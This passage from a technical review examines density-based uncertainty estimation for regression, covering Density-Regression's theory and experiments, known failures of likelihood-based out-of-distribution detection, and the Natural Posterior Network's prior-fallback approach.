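A head could learn such a slope if the noise in the training targets shrinks quickly as $z$ grows. In the toy experiment, Bui and Liu measure distance by summing the absolute differences between features. With that distance and a kernel of width $b$, the variance grows in every direction only if each weight in $s(z)$ is smaller than $1/b$ in absolute value. Training does not enforce this limit, but the intervals in their plot of the cubic widen on both sides, so the problem did not appear there.

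### Close to the data

The other extreme in Theorem 3.5, a variance of zero on very familiar inputs, does not occur with a smooth density fitted to features that vary. The average distance $d(z)$ can reach zero only if all the training features are the same. For a single standard Gaussian feature, the smallest value of $d(z)$ is 0.80, at the centre, where the density is 0.40. Bui and Liu's proof assumes that the density goes to infinity as the distance goes to zero.

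Fortunately, this limit cannot be reached. In the cubic example, the targets have a standard deviation of 3 even in the middle of the training range, so a model that predicted a single value there would almost always be wrong. Something similar can happen with a Gaussian mixture if one component shrinks onto a single training vector during fitting, since the density at that vector then grows without bound. Setting a minimum size for the covariance prevents this.

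### Gaps and narrow directions

Between these extremes, average distance can be a poor measure of unfamiliarity. Suppose that half the training features cluster around −3 and half around 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average distance to the training features is 3.00 at the midpoint, where there are no data, and 3.04 at the centre of either cluster, because half of the features are about 6 away. A model that is distance-aware in Bui and Liu's sense would therefore have to be slightly more confident in the gap than in the middle of a cluster.

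The density is correctly higher at a cluster centre, where it is close to 2, than at the midpoint, where it is about $10^{-195}$. Theorem 3.6 is false in this case, but Density-Regression behaves better than the theorem requires. This matters for problems like the cell-counting task in which Gustafsson and colleagues left a middle range of counts out of the training data. Distance to the *nearest* training vector, which is closer to what Detlefsen and colleagues used, would also identify the gap.

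The density is much less useful for setting the interval's width. If $s(z)$ is the same at both points, the standard deviation at the midpoint is more than $10^{97}$ times larger than at a cluster centre. An interval that wide would contain the true target, but it would show only that the input is unfamiliar.

With two or more features, the theorem can fail even for a single Gaussian. Suppose both features have mean zero, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1. The average distance to the training data is 3.0 from the point $(3, 0)$ and 2.2 from the point $(0, 2)$, but the log-density is 4.5 below its peak at the first point and 200 below it at the second. The second point is farther out relative to the spread of the data, because it is 20 standard deviations from the mean in the second feature. The density again seems the better guide, unless the second feature is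 irrelevant to the target.

### The effect of many features

In the previous section's example with 100 features, ordinary inputs got very different predictive variances, and this effect grows with the number of features. For $D$ independent standard Gaussian features, the squared length $\|z\|^2$ has a variance of $2D$, so the log-density has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D/2}$. The last column of the table shows how much the predictive variance changes when the log-density falls by one standard deviation, before any refit of the head. The three largest feature counts are those of the networks in Bui and Liu's Density-Softmax experiments.

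| Number of features | Standard deviation of the log-density | Factor by which the variance changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 290 |
| 128 | 8.0 | 3,000 |
| 640 | 17.9 | 59 million |
| 2,048 | 32.0 | $8 \times 10^{13}$ |

With 64 features, two ordinary inputs can thus get variances that differ by a factor of nearly 300, and the refit cannot remove this variation. Correlation between the features does not reduce it. As long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, an invertible linear map turns correlated Gaussian features into independent ones. This map changes every log-density by the same constant, so the standard deviation of the log-density is still $\sqrt{D/2}$. If the fitted density is much wider than the data in some directions, for example because of a minimum variance, those directions contribute little and the variation is smaller.

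The same variation can hide a real shift. Moving one feature by three standard deviations lowers the average log-density by 4.5, whatever the number of features. That drop is more than six times the ordinary standard deviation of the log-density when there is one feature, but less than one standard deviation when there are 64, because the other 63 features add their own random variation.

High density also no longer means that a point is close to the training data. With 64 features, the density is highest at the origin, but a typical vector has length 8, and fewer than one training vector in 500 million would be shorter than 4. Nearly all the data lie in a thin shell around an almost empty centre. The density at the centre is $e^{32}$ times higher than in the shell, so with $s(z)$ fixed, the predicted standard deviation there would be about 9 million times smaller. Average distance to the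 training data is also misleading. It is about 8 from the origin and 11.3 from a typical vector, so the almost empty centre counts as closest to the data.

### Changing the coordinates

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how the coordinates stretch the space. For a standard Gaussian feature $z$, the density at 0 is 90 times the density at 3. Replacing $z$ with $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, preserves all the information in the feature because the map is invertible. The new feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so the two points, now at 0.5 and 0.9987, both have a density of 1. If $s$ is constant, Density-Regression gives the second point 90 times the variance of the first in the original coordinates, but the same variance in the new ones.

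Linear maps are harmless in this respect, because the refit can absorb the constant factor they introduce. A nonlinear map changes the ratios between densities, and Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that it can change them almost arbitrarily. Let $p$ be the true density of a single variable and $\rho$ any continuous function that stays above some positive number. Define

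$$f(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{\rho(t)}\,dt$$

The slope of $f$ at $x$ is $p(x)/\rho(x)$. A change of variables divides the density by the slope, so the new density at $f(x)$ is $\rho(x)$. With several variables, transforming one of them this way is enough. An invertible map can therefore give the data points any ranking by density, even when the density model is perfect.

Requiring the features to follow a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not help. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier. They map the data to a uniform distribution, then swap the two points with a half-turn that fades to no rotation a short distance away. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first map restores the original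 distribution.

Low probability and low density are also different. Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this with an image that is almost entirely black, with a few white pixels. Suppose about one pixel in a thousand is white, and the white pixels have nearly identical colour values while the black ones cover a range of shades with a thousand times the volume. The two densities are then equal, so no density threshold would mark the white pixels as unusual. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an analytic example in which changing variables makes a density-based anomaly search fail in a similar way.

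Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem also affects learned features, even if there are few of them and they contain only what the task requires. Two networks could make identical predictions but stretch their features differently, so different inputs would appear unfamiliar when judged by feature density. The average distance $d(z)$ also depends on the coordinates, so distance awareness is always relative to a particular feature space. This rules out a general guarantee that low density means far from the training data, but it does not show that ordinary training produces features as unhelpful as the constructed ones.

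The ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because the same determinant appears in both and cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore regard density ratios as more promising. However, using a ratio requires choosing the second density, which is an explicit guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Using a plain density makes such a guess implicitly, since it equals the ratio to a uniform background in the coordinates the network happens to use.

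### Foreign images with high density

Density models also fail on real data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on one dataset and computed the likelihood of images from another. They report the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

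| Training images | Unseen images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the model assigned a higher density to the foreign images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value is about 2,300 nats of log-density for the whole image. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern, as did RealNVP, a flow built from coupling layers like those in Density-Regression. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

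Nalisnick and colleagues then split the log-density into a Gaussian term and a determinant term. Under the Gaussian term alone, house numbers were slightly less likely than the training photographs, as they should be. The determinant term outweighed this difference and made the house numbers more likely overall. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image still gave higher density to the house numbers.

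Their analysis of that version compares the average log-density of foreign data $q$ with that of the training data $p^*$. If both have the same mean, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at the mean and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. For this version of Glow the relevant derivatives are negative, so data that vary less than the training data get a higher density. The house numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and smaller variances in all three colour channels. Fading images toward grey, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood as well, and images of a single constant colour scored highest of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

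This is the same effect as the empty centre of the 64-dimensional Gaussian. If the features of foreign inputs had the same mean as those of familiar inputs but half the spread, their average log-density would be 24 units *higher*. With $s(z)$ fixed, Density-Regression would give the foreign inputs a standard deviation about 160,000 times smaller.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue that familiar inputs belong to the typical set, where the log-density is close to its average over the training distribution, and need not lie where the density is highest. Their test compares the likelihoods of new inputs with the range observed for familiar data, and it detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. A regression method based on this idea would widen the prediction when the density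 is unusually high or unusually low, whereas Density-Regression narrows it when the density is high. Le Lan and Dinh show that the test still depends on the choice of coordinates, because mapping the data to a uniform distribution makes all points equally typical.

Other researchers have focused on how simple the images are. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. Correcting the likelihood for complexity produced a detector that matched or outperformed the best methods of the time. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes likelihood-based detection as most prone to fail when the new data are simpler than the training data.

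An exact identity shows why simplicity can matter so much:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the foreign data, which is low when they vary little. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ from the model's distribution. In the example with half the usual spread, the divergence lowers the average log-density by 20, but the entropy is 44 lower than that of the training data, which raises the average log-density by 44, for a net rise of 24. Foreign data can therefore differ clearly from the training data and still have a higher average log-density.

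The image experiments used densities over pixels, so they do not show that a density over penultimate features fails in the same way. There are fewer features than pixels, and training has already shaped them around a task. Bui and Liu list the pixel results among the limitations of Density-Regression and say the method can reduce overconfidence if unfamiliar features have lower density than familiar ones. Anyone with a sample of unfamiliar data can check this condition before using the method by comparing the sample's log-densities with those of held-out familiar data.

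Some indirect evidence suggests that the condition can hold. Bui and Liu trained a Density-Softmax classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs from other classes. Its predictions on CIFAR-100 had higher entropy than those of the competing methods, while its entropy on CIFAR-10 test images stayed low. A lower feature density on CIFAR-100 would produce this result. However, the two datasets have similar pixel statistics, so the comparison does not test simpler foreign images, where pixel densities failed most clearly.

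## What the Density-Regression experiments show

In 2024, Bui and Liu tested Density-Regression on the cubic toy problem, on nine standard datasets without distribution shift, and on three tasks with distribution shift: forecasting temperature, rating wine and estimating depth in photographs. The table compares how much its error (the root mean squared error of the predicted mean) and its average width (the sharpness score) grow under each shift. Familiar data come from the same source as the training data.

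| Test | Error, familiar data | Error, shifted data | Growth | Width, familiar data | Width, shifted data | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one station to another | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.8-fold | 0.09 | 0.09 | none |
| Wine, red to white | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.4-fold | 1.16 | 1.07 | 0.9-fold |
| Depth, indoor to perturbed indoor | 0.036 | 0.060 | 1.7-fold | 0.038 | 0.045 | 1.2-fold |
| Depth, indoor to outdoor | 0.036 | 0.360 | 9.9-fold | 0.038 | 0.136 | 3.6-fold |

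The error grew faster than the width every time, and on the wines the predictions became narrower while the errors increased.

### The cubic and the unshifted datasets

For the cubic, Bui and Liu plot intervals that widen on both sides of the training range, but they give no scores. They also used a kernel density estimate here instead of the normalizing flow from the other experiments, so the plot does not test the flow.

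The nine unshifted datasets come from the UCI repository, a public collection that includes data on concrete strength, house prices and the resistance of yacht hulls. Density-Regression had the lowest calibration error on seven of them, though often by less than the spread between runs. On Boston house prices, it scored 0.22 ± 0.12 and the deep ensemble scored 0.25 ± 0.16. The ensemble had a better likelihood on all nine. Dividing by the density therefore did little harm on familiar data, but these experiments did not include unfamiliar inputs.

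### Weather

The weather models predict hourly temperature from 14 quantities, such as pressure and humidity, recorded every ten minutes. Bui and Liu trained them on 2009 to 2016 data from the Beutenberg station in Germany, then tested them on familiar data from that station and on 2022 data from another station, Saaleaue. The shift therefore involves both place and year. They ran ten random seeds. The table shows four of the nine methods, including MC dropout, which averages many predictions made with random units switched off. A lower negative log-likelihood is better.

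| Method | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, shifted | Negative log-likelihood, shifted | Width, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian network | 0.47 ± 0.29 | 0.58 ± 0.35 | −1.76 ± 0.46 | 0.09 |
| MC dropout | 0.81 ± 0.26 | 0.32 ± 0.24 | −2.52 ± 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.62 ± 0.20 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | −2.44 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Density-Regression | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | −2.16 ± 0.16 | 0.09 |

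Bui and Liu mark the shifted calibration error of 0.23 as significantly better than the others. If the spreads are standard deviations over the ten seeds, an ordinary t-test against the ensemble gives a p-value of about 0.7, so that difference is not statistically significant. The improvement over the plain network is much clearer, with a p-value of about 0.01.

Density-Regression ranked seventh of the nine methods on likelihood at the new station, and its gap to the ensemble is too large to be chance. The likelihood scores appear to be twice the usual negative log-likelihood without its constant, as in the demonstration code's loss, but this does not change the ranking. Likelihood and calibration error can disagree because they treat large misses differently. A target 10 predicted standard deviations from the mean adds about as much to the calibration error as one 3 away, since both lie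 outside nearly every interval, but the squared-error term in the negative log-likelihood is 50 for the target 10 away and 4.5 for the one 3 away. Density-Regression's results would fit a model that is usually right about its uncertainty but sometimes misses by many standard deviations, which is the failure that a feature density should prevent.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports a similar split on shifted California housing data, where a deep ensemble had the best likelihood and a single network had the best calibration. A network can therefore beat an ensemble on calibration under a shift without using a feature density.

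The average width of Density-Regression's intervals did not change at the new station, whereas the intervals of SNGP and DUE, two other single-pass methods, widened by 40 to 50%. Bui and Liu also plot one day of predictions at the new station. Density-Regression's intervals contained the true temperature throughout that day and were wider where the prediction was wrong. This is the intended behaviour, but a single day does not show how common it is.

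### Wine

The wine models predict a quality score from chemical measurements of vinho verde, a Portuguese wine. Bui and Liu trained on red wines and tested on both red and white. They report how much results varied between runs for this test but state the number of seeds only for the weather test.

On the white wines, Density-Regression had a calibration error of 0.43 ± 0.20, compared with 0.44 ± 0.22 for the ensemble and 0.49 ± 0.38 for the plain network. Its likelihood equalled the ensemble's. Its average width fell by 8% and the plain network's fell by 9%, from 1.14 to 1.04, so the density made almost no difference to how the width responded to the shift.

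Calibration error was *lower* on the white wines than on the red ones, where it was 0.68. The units explain this, because the errors are in points of the quality score, but the widths appear to be in standardised units, in which the training scores have a standard deviation of 1. In points, the standard deviation of the red wines' scores is about 0.81, so the widths convert to 0.94 points for red and 0.86 for white. A Gaussian prediction with these constant widths and the reported errors would have a negative log-likelihood of 1.06 for red and 1.21 for white, exactly the values that Bui and Liu report.

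| Test data | Error in points | Width in points | Width divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wines | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| White wines | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.1 |

The predictions were far too wide for the familiar red wines. A forecaster who gave every red wine the average score would need a standard deviation of only 0.81. Calibration improved on the white wines because the errors grew and better matched the wide predictions. The plain network and the ensemble made almost equally wide predictions for the red wines, so the shared setup probably ended training before the variances had converged. Something similar may have happened with the weather data, where Density-Regression's calibration error also fell under the shift, from 0.38 to 0.23.

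The same difference in units affects the other UCI results. For Boston house prices, the table lists a width of 0.37 in standardized units and an error of 2.93 in thousands of dollars. The prices have a standard deviation of about 9.2 thousand dollars, so the width is about 3.4 thousand dollars. Comparing the listed numbers without this conversion would make the model look extremely overconfident.

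The red-to-white shift is only one way to test on wine data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) divides the wine, Boston and concrete data into two clusters by their inputs and trains mostly on one. This guarantees the test inputs differ from most of the training inputs, which is the kind of change a feature density should detect.

### Depth estimation

In the hardest test, the depth experiment, Bui and Liu trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that predicts a value for every pixel, on 27,000 indoor images with measured depths from the NYU Depth v2 dataset. The setup follows that of *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020).

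Bui and Liu tested two distribution shifts. The first perturbs indoor images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's loss. The second replaces the indoor images with street scenes from ApolloScape, a driving dataset. They don't report the spread of these results or the number of seeds, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

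| Method | Width, indoor | Width, perturbed | Width, outdoor | Calibration error, indoor | Calibration error, perturbed | Calibration error, outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian network | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.88 | 27.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.60 | 22.6 |
| Density-Regression | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.081 | 0.54 | 20.7 |

Density-Regression had the lowest calibration error of the six methods on all three test sets. On the perturbed images, its average width grew by 18%, while the widths of the plain network and the ensemble barely changed. This is the best evidence for the intended effect in the three shifted tasks, although the error grew by 66%.

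The calibration error was about 250 times as high outdoors as indoors. The size of this error depends on the number of probability levels, which its definition does not specify. If the levels are evenly spaced, the error cannot exceed roughly a third of the number of levels, so the highest outdoor error in the experiment, 27.9, requires at least 84 levels. If there were 100, the typical gap between stated and observed probability was about 3 percentage points indoors and 46 outdoors.

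Narrow intervals alone cannot produce a score of 20.7. With 100 levels, a model whose targets fell equally often above and below its predictions could score at most about 8, however overconfident it was. A score of 20.7 requires at least 80% of the targets to lie on the same side of the predicted mean. The network was probably making the same mistake on most pixels, perhaps because streets are much deeper than rooms, and the density cannot correct such a bias.

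Outdoors, Density-Regression had a negative log-likelihood of 4.47, close to the ensemble's 4.55 and far better than the plain network's 11.84. But with the same errors, a constant width of 0.136 for every pixel would have scored about 2.4, so varying the width between pixels made the outdoor predictions worse on this measure.

On the perturbed indoor images, varying the width did help. Density-Regression scored −2.23, whereas a constant width would have scored −1.28. The plain network gained about as much, scoring −1.99 instead of −0.90, so this benefit did not depend on the density either.

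On clean indoor images, Density-Regression had a worse likelihood score than the plain network (−2.12 versus −2.46), even though its error was slightly smaller. When the images were perturbed, its score improved to −2.23, while all the other methods got worse. These results are harder to explain, but one possible cause is variation in the log-density between familiar images that is unrelated to the error.

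The experiment is also limited to an older kind of network. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) compares five uncertainty methods on newer depth models with three sizes of image encoder, but none of them uses a feature density.

### What an average width can hide

The average width can stay the same even when the widths of individual predictions change. Suppose 90% of the weather predictions at the new station had a standard deviation of 0.08 and the other 10% had 0.15. The root of the mean variance would still round to 0.09. If the wider predictions were the ones with the largest errors, the method would be working as intended.

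The average is computed from squared widths, so even a few very large increases would raise it noticeably. If one prediction in a hundred became ten times as wide and the others stayed the same, the average would rise from 0.09 to 0.127. The weather result therefore rules out such increases unless many other predictions became narrower, which could happen if the head's noise estimate fell on the new data.

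A direct check would be to group the test inputs by feature density and compare error, width and coverage across the groups. Bui and Liu do not report this comparison or how far the density fell in the three shifted tasks, so it is unclear whether the density failed to detect the new weather station and the white wines or whether the head offset its effect.

Another check is the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error, which Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) calculated for 12 other methods in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. On their most severe shifts, the median correlation for deep ensembles was 0.65, but the ensembles' 95% intervals covered only 60% of the targets. The intervals tended to be wider where the errors were larger, but they were still too narrow. Under a milder shift, the ensembles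 covered 91% of targets on average but only 81% in the worst subgroup.

### Did the density cause the improvement?

Density-Regression differs from the plain Gaussian network in three ways. It computes the mean and variance with different formulas, it trains the regression head a second time, and it includes the density. A better score could come from any of these differences.

The accuracy results suggest that the density was not the only cause of the better calibration. On the concrete data, the error fell from 5.58 for the plain network to 4.94 for Density-Regression, and it fell by less on most of the other datasets. The density cancels from the mean, so a more accurate mean must come from the new formulas or the second round of training, and extra training might have the same effect without a density. A more accurate mean tends to improve calibration because smaller errors fit more easily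 inside the same intervals.

An ablation could separate these causes by setting the density to 1 for every input, while keeping the formulas and refitting the head in the same way. In the demonstration code, this only requires replacing the log-densities with zeros. Bui and Liu's paper does not include this test, and the front page of their code repository lists commands for running each method but none for removing the density. A second control could shuffle the log-densities among the inputs, which would keep their variation but remove any connection with unfamiliarity.

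The outdoor depth results show why such controls matter. The average width grew 3.6-fold with Density-Regression, but also 2.5-fold with the plain network and 3.2-fold with the ensemble, so most of the growth occurred even without a density. Without the ablation, the remaining difference between Density-Regression and the plain network could be due to either the density or the refit.

The evidence is better for Density-Softmax, the classification version. When Bui and Liu removed its density, calibration error on familiar CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.01 to 0.03. They also plotted the feature densities, which were lower for corrupted images than for clean ones and dropped further with stronger corruption, so the density detected at least this kind of shift. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to regression. For 3D object detection, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) does compare calibration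 methods with and without a density.

### Later tests on similar data

No independent replication of Density-Regression appears to have been published, but later work on the same kinds of data shows that Bui and Liu's tabular tests were fairly easy. For example, *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) adds strong Gaussian noise to the test inputs of six UCI datasets and reports that its own method became less confident on all of them. A method needs to become less confident under this noise, but that doesn't show that its increased uncertainty matches its errors.

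The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues is more demanding. Five of its seven datasets (concrete, energy, power plant, yacht and naval propulsion) are among the nine that Bui and Liu tested without a shift. Lawal and colleagues trained on one part of a physical variable's range and tested beyond it. For example, they trained on concrete up to 28 days old and predicted the strength of older concrete.

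Eleven of the methods always return an interval. Across all seven datasets, their 95% intervals covered between 40% and 75% of the targets on average. On the yacht data, the typical error grew 70-fold. Coverage fell most where the error grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74, because the intervals did not widen enough to match the larger errors.

Density-Regression's results for Gaussian processes are relevant because a Gaussian process usually increases its predictive variance with distance from the training inputs, at a rate set by a function called the kernel. With one standard kernel, the intervals for naval propulsion covered every target but were twice as wide as the full range of targets. On the energy data, intervals from the same kernel covered only 8% of targets.

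Tuning the methods on the training range did not solve this problem. Improvement on validation data from that range had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with improvement beyond it. Density-Regression has the same difficulty. Bui and Liu fit both the density and the regression head to in-distribution data, which cannot show how fast errors will grow outside that distribution.

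## Falling back on a prior when density is low

Density-Regression sets no upper limit on the variance. An alternative is to choose a default prediction for when the model has no relevant data, and to move the model's prediction toward it as the density falls. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, use the term evidential deep learning for networks that can fall back on a prior, a belief set before seeing any data, when an input is unfamiliar. They warn that good uncertainty estimates are hard to get this way and list density estimation among the remedies.

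The Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) falls back on a prior when the feature density is low. Robust regression under covariate shift is derived from a different starting point but has a similar formula, which uses a ratio of two densities.

### Counting imaginary observations

To estimate the mean and variance of a Gaussian from a few measurements, Bayesian statistics combines them with a prior. The standard prior for a Gaussian acts like a set of earlier, imaginary measurements. It is described by the number of these measurements, $n^{\text{prior}}$, and their averages of $y$ and $y^2$, written as the pair $\chi^{\text{prior}}$. The first entry of $\chi$ is a mean and the second is a second moment. The updated $\chi$ is the average over the real and imaginary measurements together.

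Charpentier and colleagues apply this update separately to every input. An encoder turns the input into a short feature vector $z$, which has between 4 and 32 components in their experiments. A linear layer predicts the statistics $\chi(x)$ from $z$, and a normalizing flow supplies the density, which becomes a pseudo-count:

$$n(x) = N_H\, p(z)$$

$N_H$ is a constant called the certainty budget, and $H$ is the number of features. The prediction then uses the weighted average

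$$\chi^{\text{post}} = \frac{n^{\text{prior}}\chi^{\text{prior}} + n(x)\,\chi(x)}{n^{\text{prior}} + n(x)}, \qquad n^{\text{post}} = n^{\text{prior}} + n(x)$$

For regression, they standardise the targets and set the prior mean to 0, the prior second moment to 100 and the prior count to 1. The default therefore has the same mean as the training targets and ten times their standard deviation.

If the network predicts a mean of 2 with a variance of 0.25, its second moment is 2² + 0.25 = 4.25. The spread parameter in the table is the averaged second moment minus the square of the averaged mean.

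| Pseudo-count $n$ | Mean | Second moment | Spread parameter | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.98 | 5.21 | 1.29 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 170 |

The mean moves to the default along with the spread, whereas in Density-Regression a low density changes only the spread.

The intervals in the last column are wider than a Gaussian with the same spread would give, because the mean and variance are uncertain when the count is low. Averaging over that uncertainty produces a Student distribution with $n^{\text{post}}$ degrees of freedom, whose variance is infinite at two degrees of freedom or fewer. As the density goes to zero, the 95% interval extends about 180 on either side of the mean, compared with 19.6 for a Gaussian with variance 100. Charpentier and colleagues describe their default as a normal distribution with a standard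 deviation of 10, which would give the narrower interval, so it is worth checking which one the software returns.

### Adding to the variance instead of multiplying it

Let $w = n/(n+1)$ be the weight on the network's own statistics, with $\mu$ and $v$ its predicted mean and variance. With this prior, the spread parameter is

$$w\,v + (1-w)\cdot 100 + w(1-w)\,\mu^2$$

and for large counts it is close to $v + (100 + \mu^2)/n$. NatPN thus *adds* a term that grows as the density falls, whereas Density-Regression multiplies the noise estimate.

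Density-Regression and NatPN behave differently on familiar inputs. With 16 independent Gaussian features, a difference of one standard deviation in log-density changes the count about 17-fold. In Density-Regression, the variance would also change 17-fold. In NatPN, further variation in density has almost no effect once the count is high enough. If the counts are 10,000 and 170,000, the prior adds about 0.01 to the first spread and less than 0.001 to the second, which hardly matters when $v$ is 0.25.

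The cubic example shows how the method handles an unfamiliar input. The training targets have a standard deviation of about 24.4, so the prediction of 160 at $x = 6$ is 6.6 in standardised units. If the pseudo-count there is 99, the mean becomes 158 and the standard deviation implied by the spread parameter is 29. The true value of 216 is then just under two standard deviations from this mean. The implied standard deviation would be nearly the same if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3, because the added term does not depend on the noise.

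Even so, the method needs a large fall in density away from the training data. On familiar inputs, the added term must stay well below the noise variance, or every prediction will be too wide. Keeping it under a tenth of the noise variance requires a count of about 66,000 there, so the density must fall roughly 670-fold between the training data and $x = 6$. With the smaller noise, both the required count on familiar inputs and the required fall in density are 100 times larger.

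If the density drops much further, the prediction at $x = 6$ returns to the default mean of 0 and the error rises from 56 to 216, which is still within the default standard deviation of 244. But at $x = 20$ the true value is 8,000, about 33 default standard deviations from the mean. The default limits how wide the prediction can become, so it has to be wide enough for the largest error anyone expects.

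### How large the certainty budget should be

A density integrates to 1, so the pseudo-counts integrate to $N_H$ over the whole feature space. Raising the count in one region lowers it elsewhere, so training on familiar data alone can reduce the count on unfamiliar data.

The right budget depends on the number of features, because densities become tiny in many dimensions. If the $H$ features follow a standard Gaussian, the average density at a training point is $(4\pi)^{-H/2}$, which is 1/158 for 4 features and about 1/600,000,000 for 16. With a fixed budget, the pseudo-counts would be close to zero even on the training data, and the prior would dominate the predictions everywhere. Charpentier and colleagues therefore let the budget grow exponentially with $H$ and choose between $e^{H/2}$, $e^{H}$ and $(4\pi)^{H/2}$. The last makes the average pseudo-count exactly 1 for standard Gaussian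 features.

They tested the alternatives on several tasks. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, each with a flow of eight radial layers.

| Certainty budget | 4 features | 16 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 82.8% | 10.1% |
| Number of training examples | 88.0% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| $e^{H/2}$ | 68.5% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| $e^{H}$ | 84.5% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
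| $(4\pi)^{H/2}$ | 86.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |

With 32 features and a budget of 1, the classifier did no better than guessing among ten classes, as expected if the prior determined every prediction. But a 16-layer flow with the same budget reached 84% accuracy. With 4 features, the exponential formulas give small budgets, and using the number of training examples as the budget worked better.

The encoder can also change the pseudo-counts by rescaling its features. With 16 features, shrinking each one by a factor of 1.54 raises every pseudo-count about 1,000-fold, so a pseudo-count of 500 does not mean that the training set contains 500 similar examples.

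### Training the density and the predictor together

NatPN trains the encoder, the linear layer and the flow jointly. The loss for each training pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q^{\text{post}}}\big[\log p(y\mid\theta)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{H}\big[Q^{\text{post}}\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown mean and variance of the target, $Q^{\text{post}}$ is their distribution after the update, and $\mathbb{H}$ is its entropy. The first term rewards distributions that make the observed target likely, and the second rewards higher entropy, with a weight $\lambda$ chosen by grid search.

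For a Gaussian target, the first term can be written as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\log v + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{v} + \log 2\pi\right] + \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n} + \log\frac{n}{2} - \psi\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)\right]$$

where $\mu$, $v$ and $n$ now denote the mean, spread and count after the update, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first bracket is the ordinary Gaussian loss. The second is a penalty for low counts, which is 1.14 at a count of 1, 0.10 at 10 and 0.01 at 100.

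This levelling off makes joint training possible. Density-Regression has to freeze the extractor so that it doesn't shrink the features, but in NatPN the gain from shrinking them fades as the count grows. For large counts the penalty is about $1/n$ and the entropy falls as $\log n$, so these two terms balance at $n = 1/\lambda$. Charpentier and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ up to $10^{-5}$, which put the balance at 100,000 or more. The prior's contribution to the spread also pushes up the counts on training data.

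For the more complex datasets, they also train the flow with the other parts frozen, both before and after the joint phase. They found that this improved the uncertainty estimates.

### Theorem 1 and distant inputs

By Theorem 1, for almost any input, the density tends to zero as the input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, so the pseudo-count in NatPN also tends to zero. The theorem requires independent rows, which rules out collapsed features.

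Charpentier and colleagues conclude that the prediction returns to the prior. The theorem alone does not quite establish this, because the update multiplies the count by the predicted statistics, which can grow as the features move away from the training data. The count must fall faster than the statistics grow, and it does with a radial flow because the flow's density has a Gaussian tail.

The NatPN experiments include inputs of this kind, produced by leaving out the usual rescaling. On both bike rentals and indoor depth, NatPN separated these inputs from familiar ones perfectly. The comparison method, evidential regression, did poorly on both. Its network outputs the parameters of the prior-like distribution directly, including the counts, without using a density, so the counts can extrapolate as freely as an ordinary predicted variance.

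### Bike rentals in other seasons

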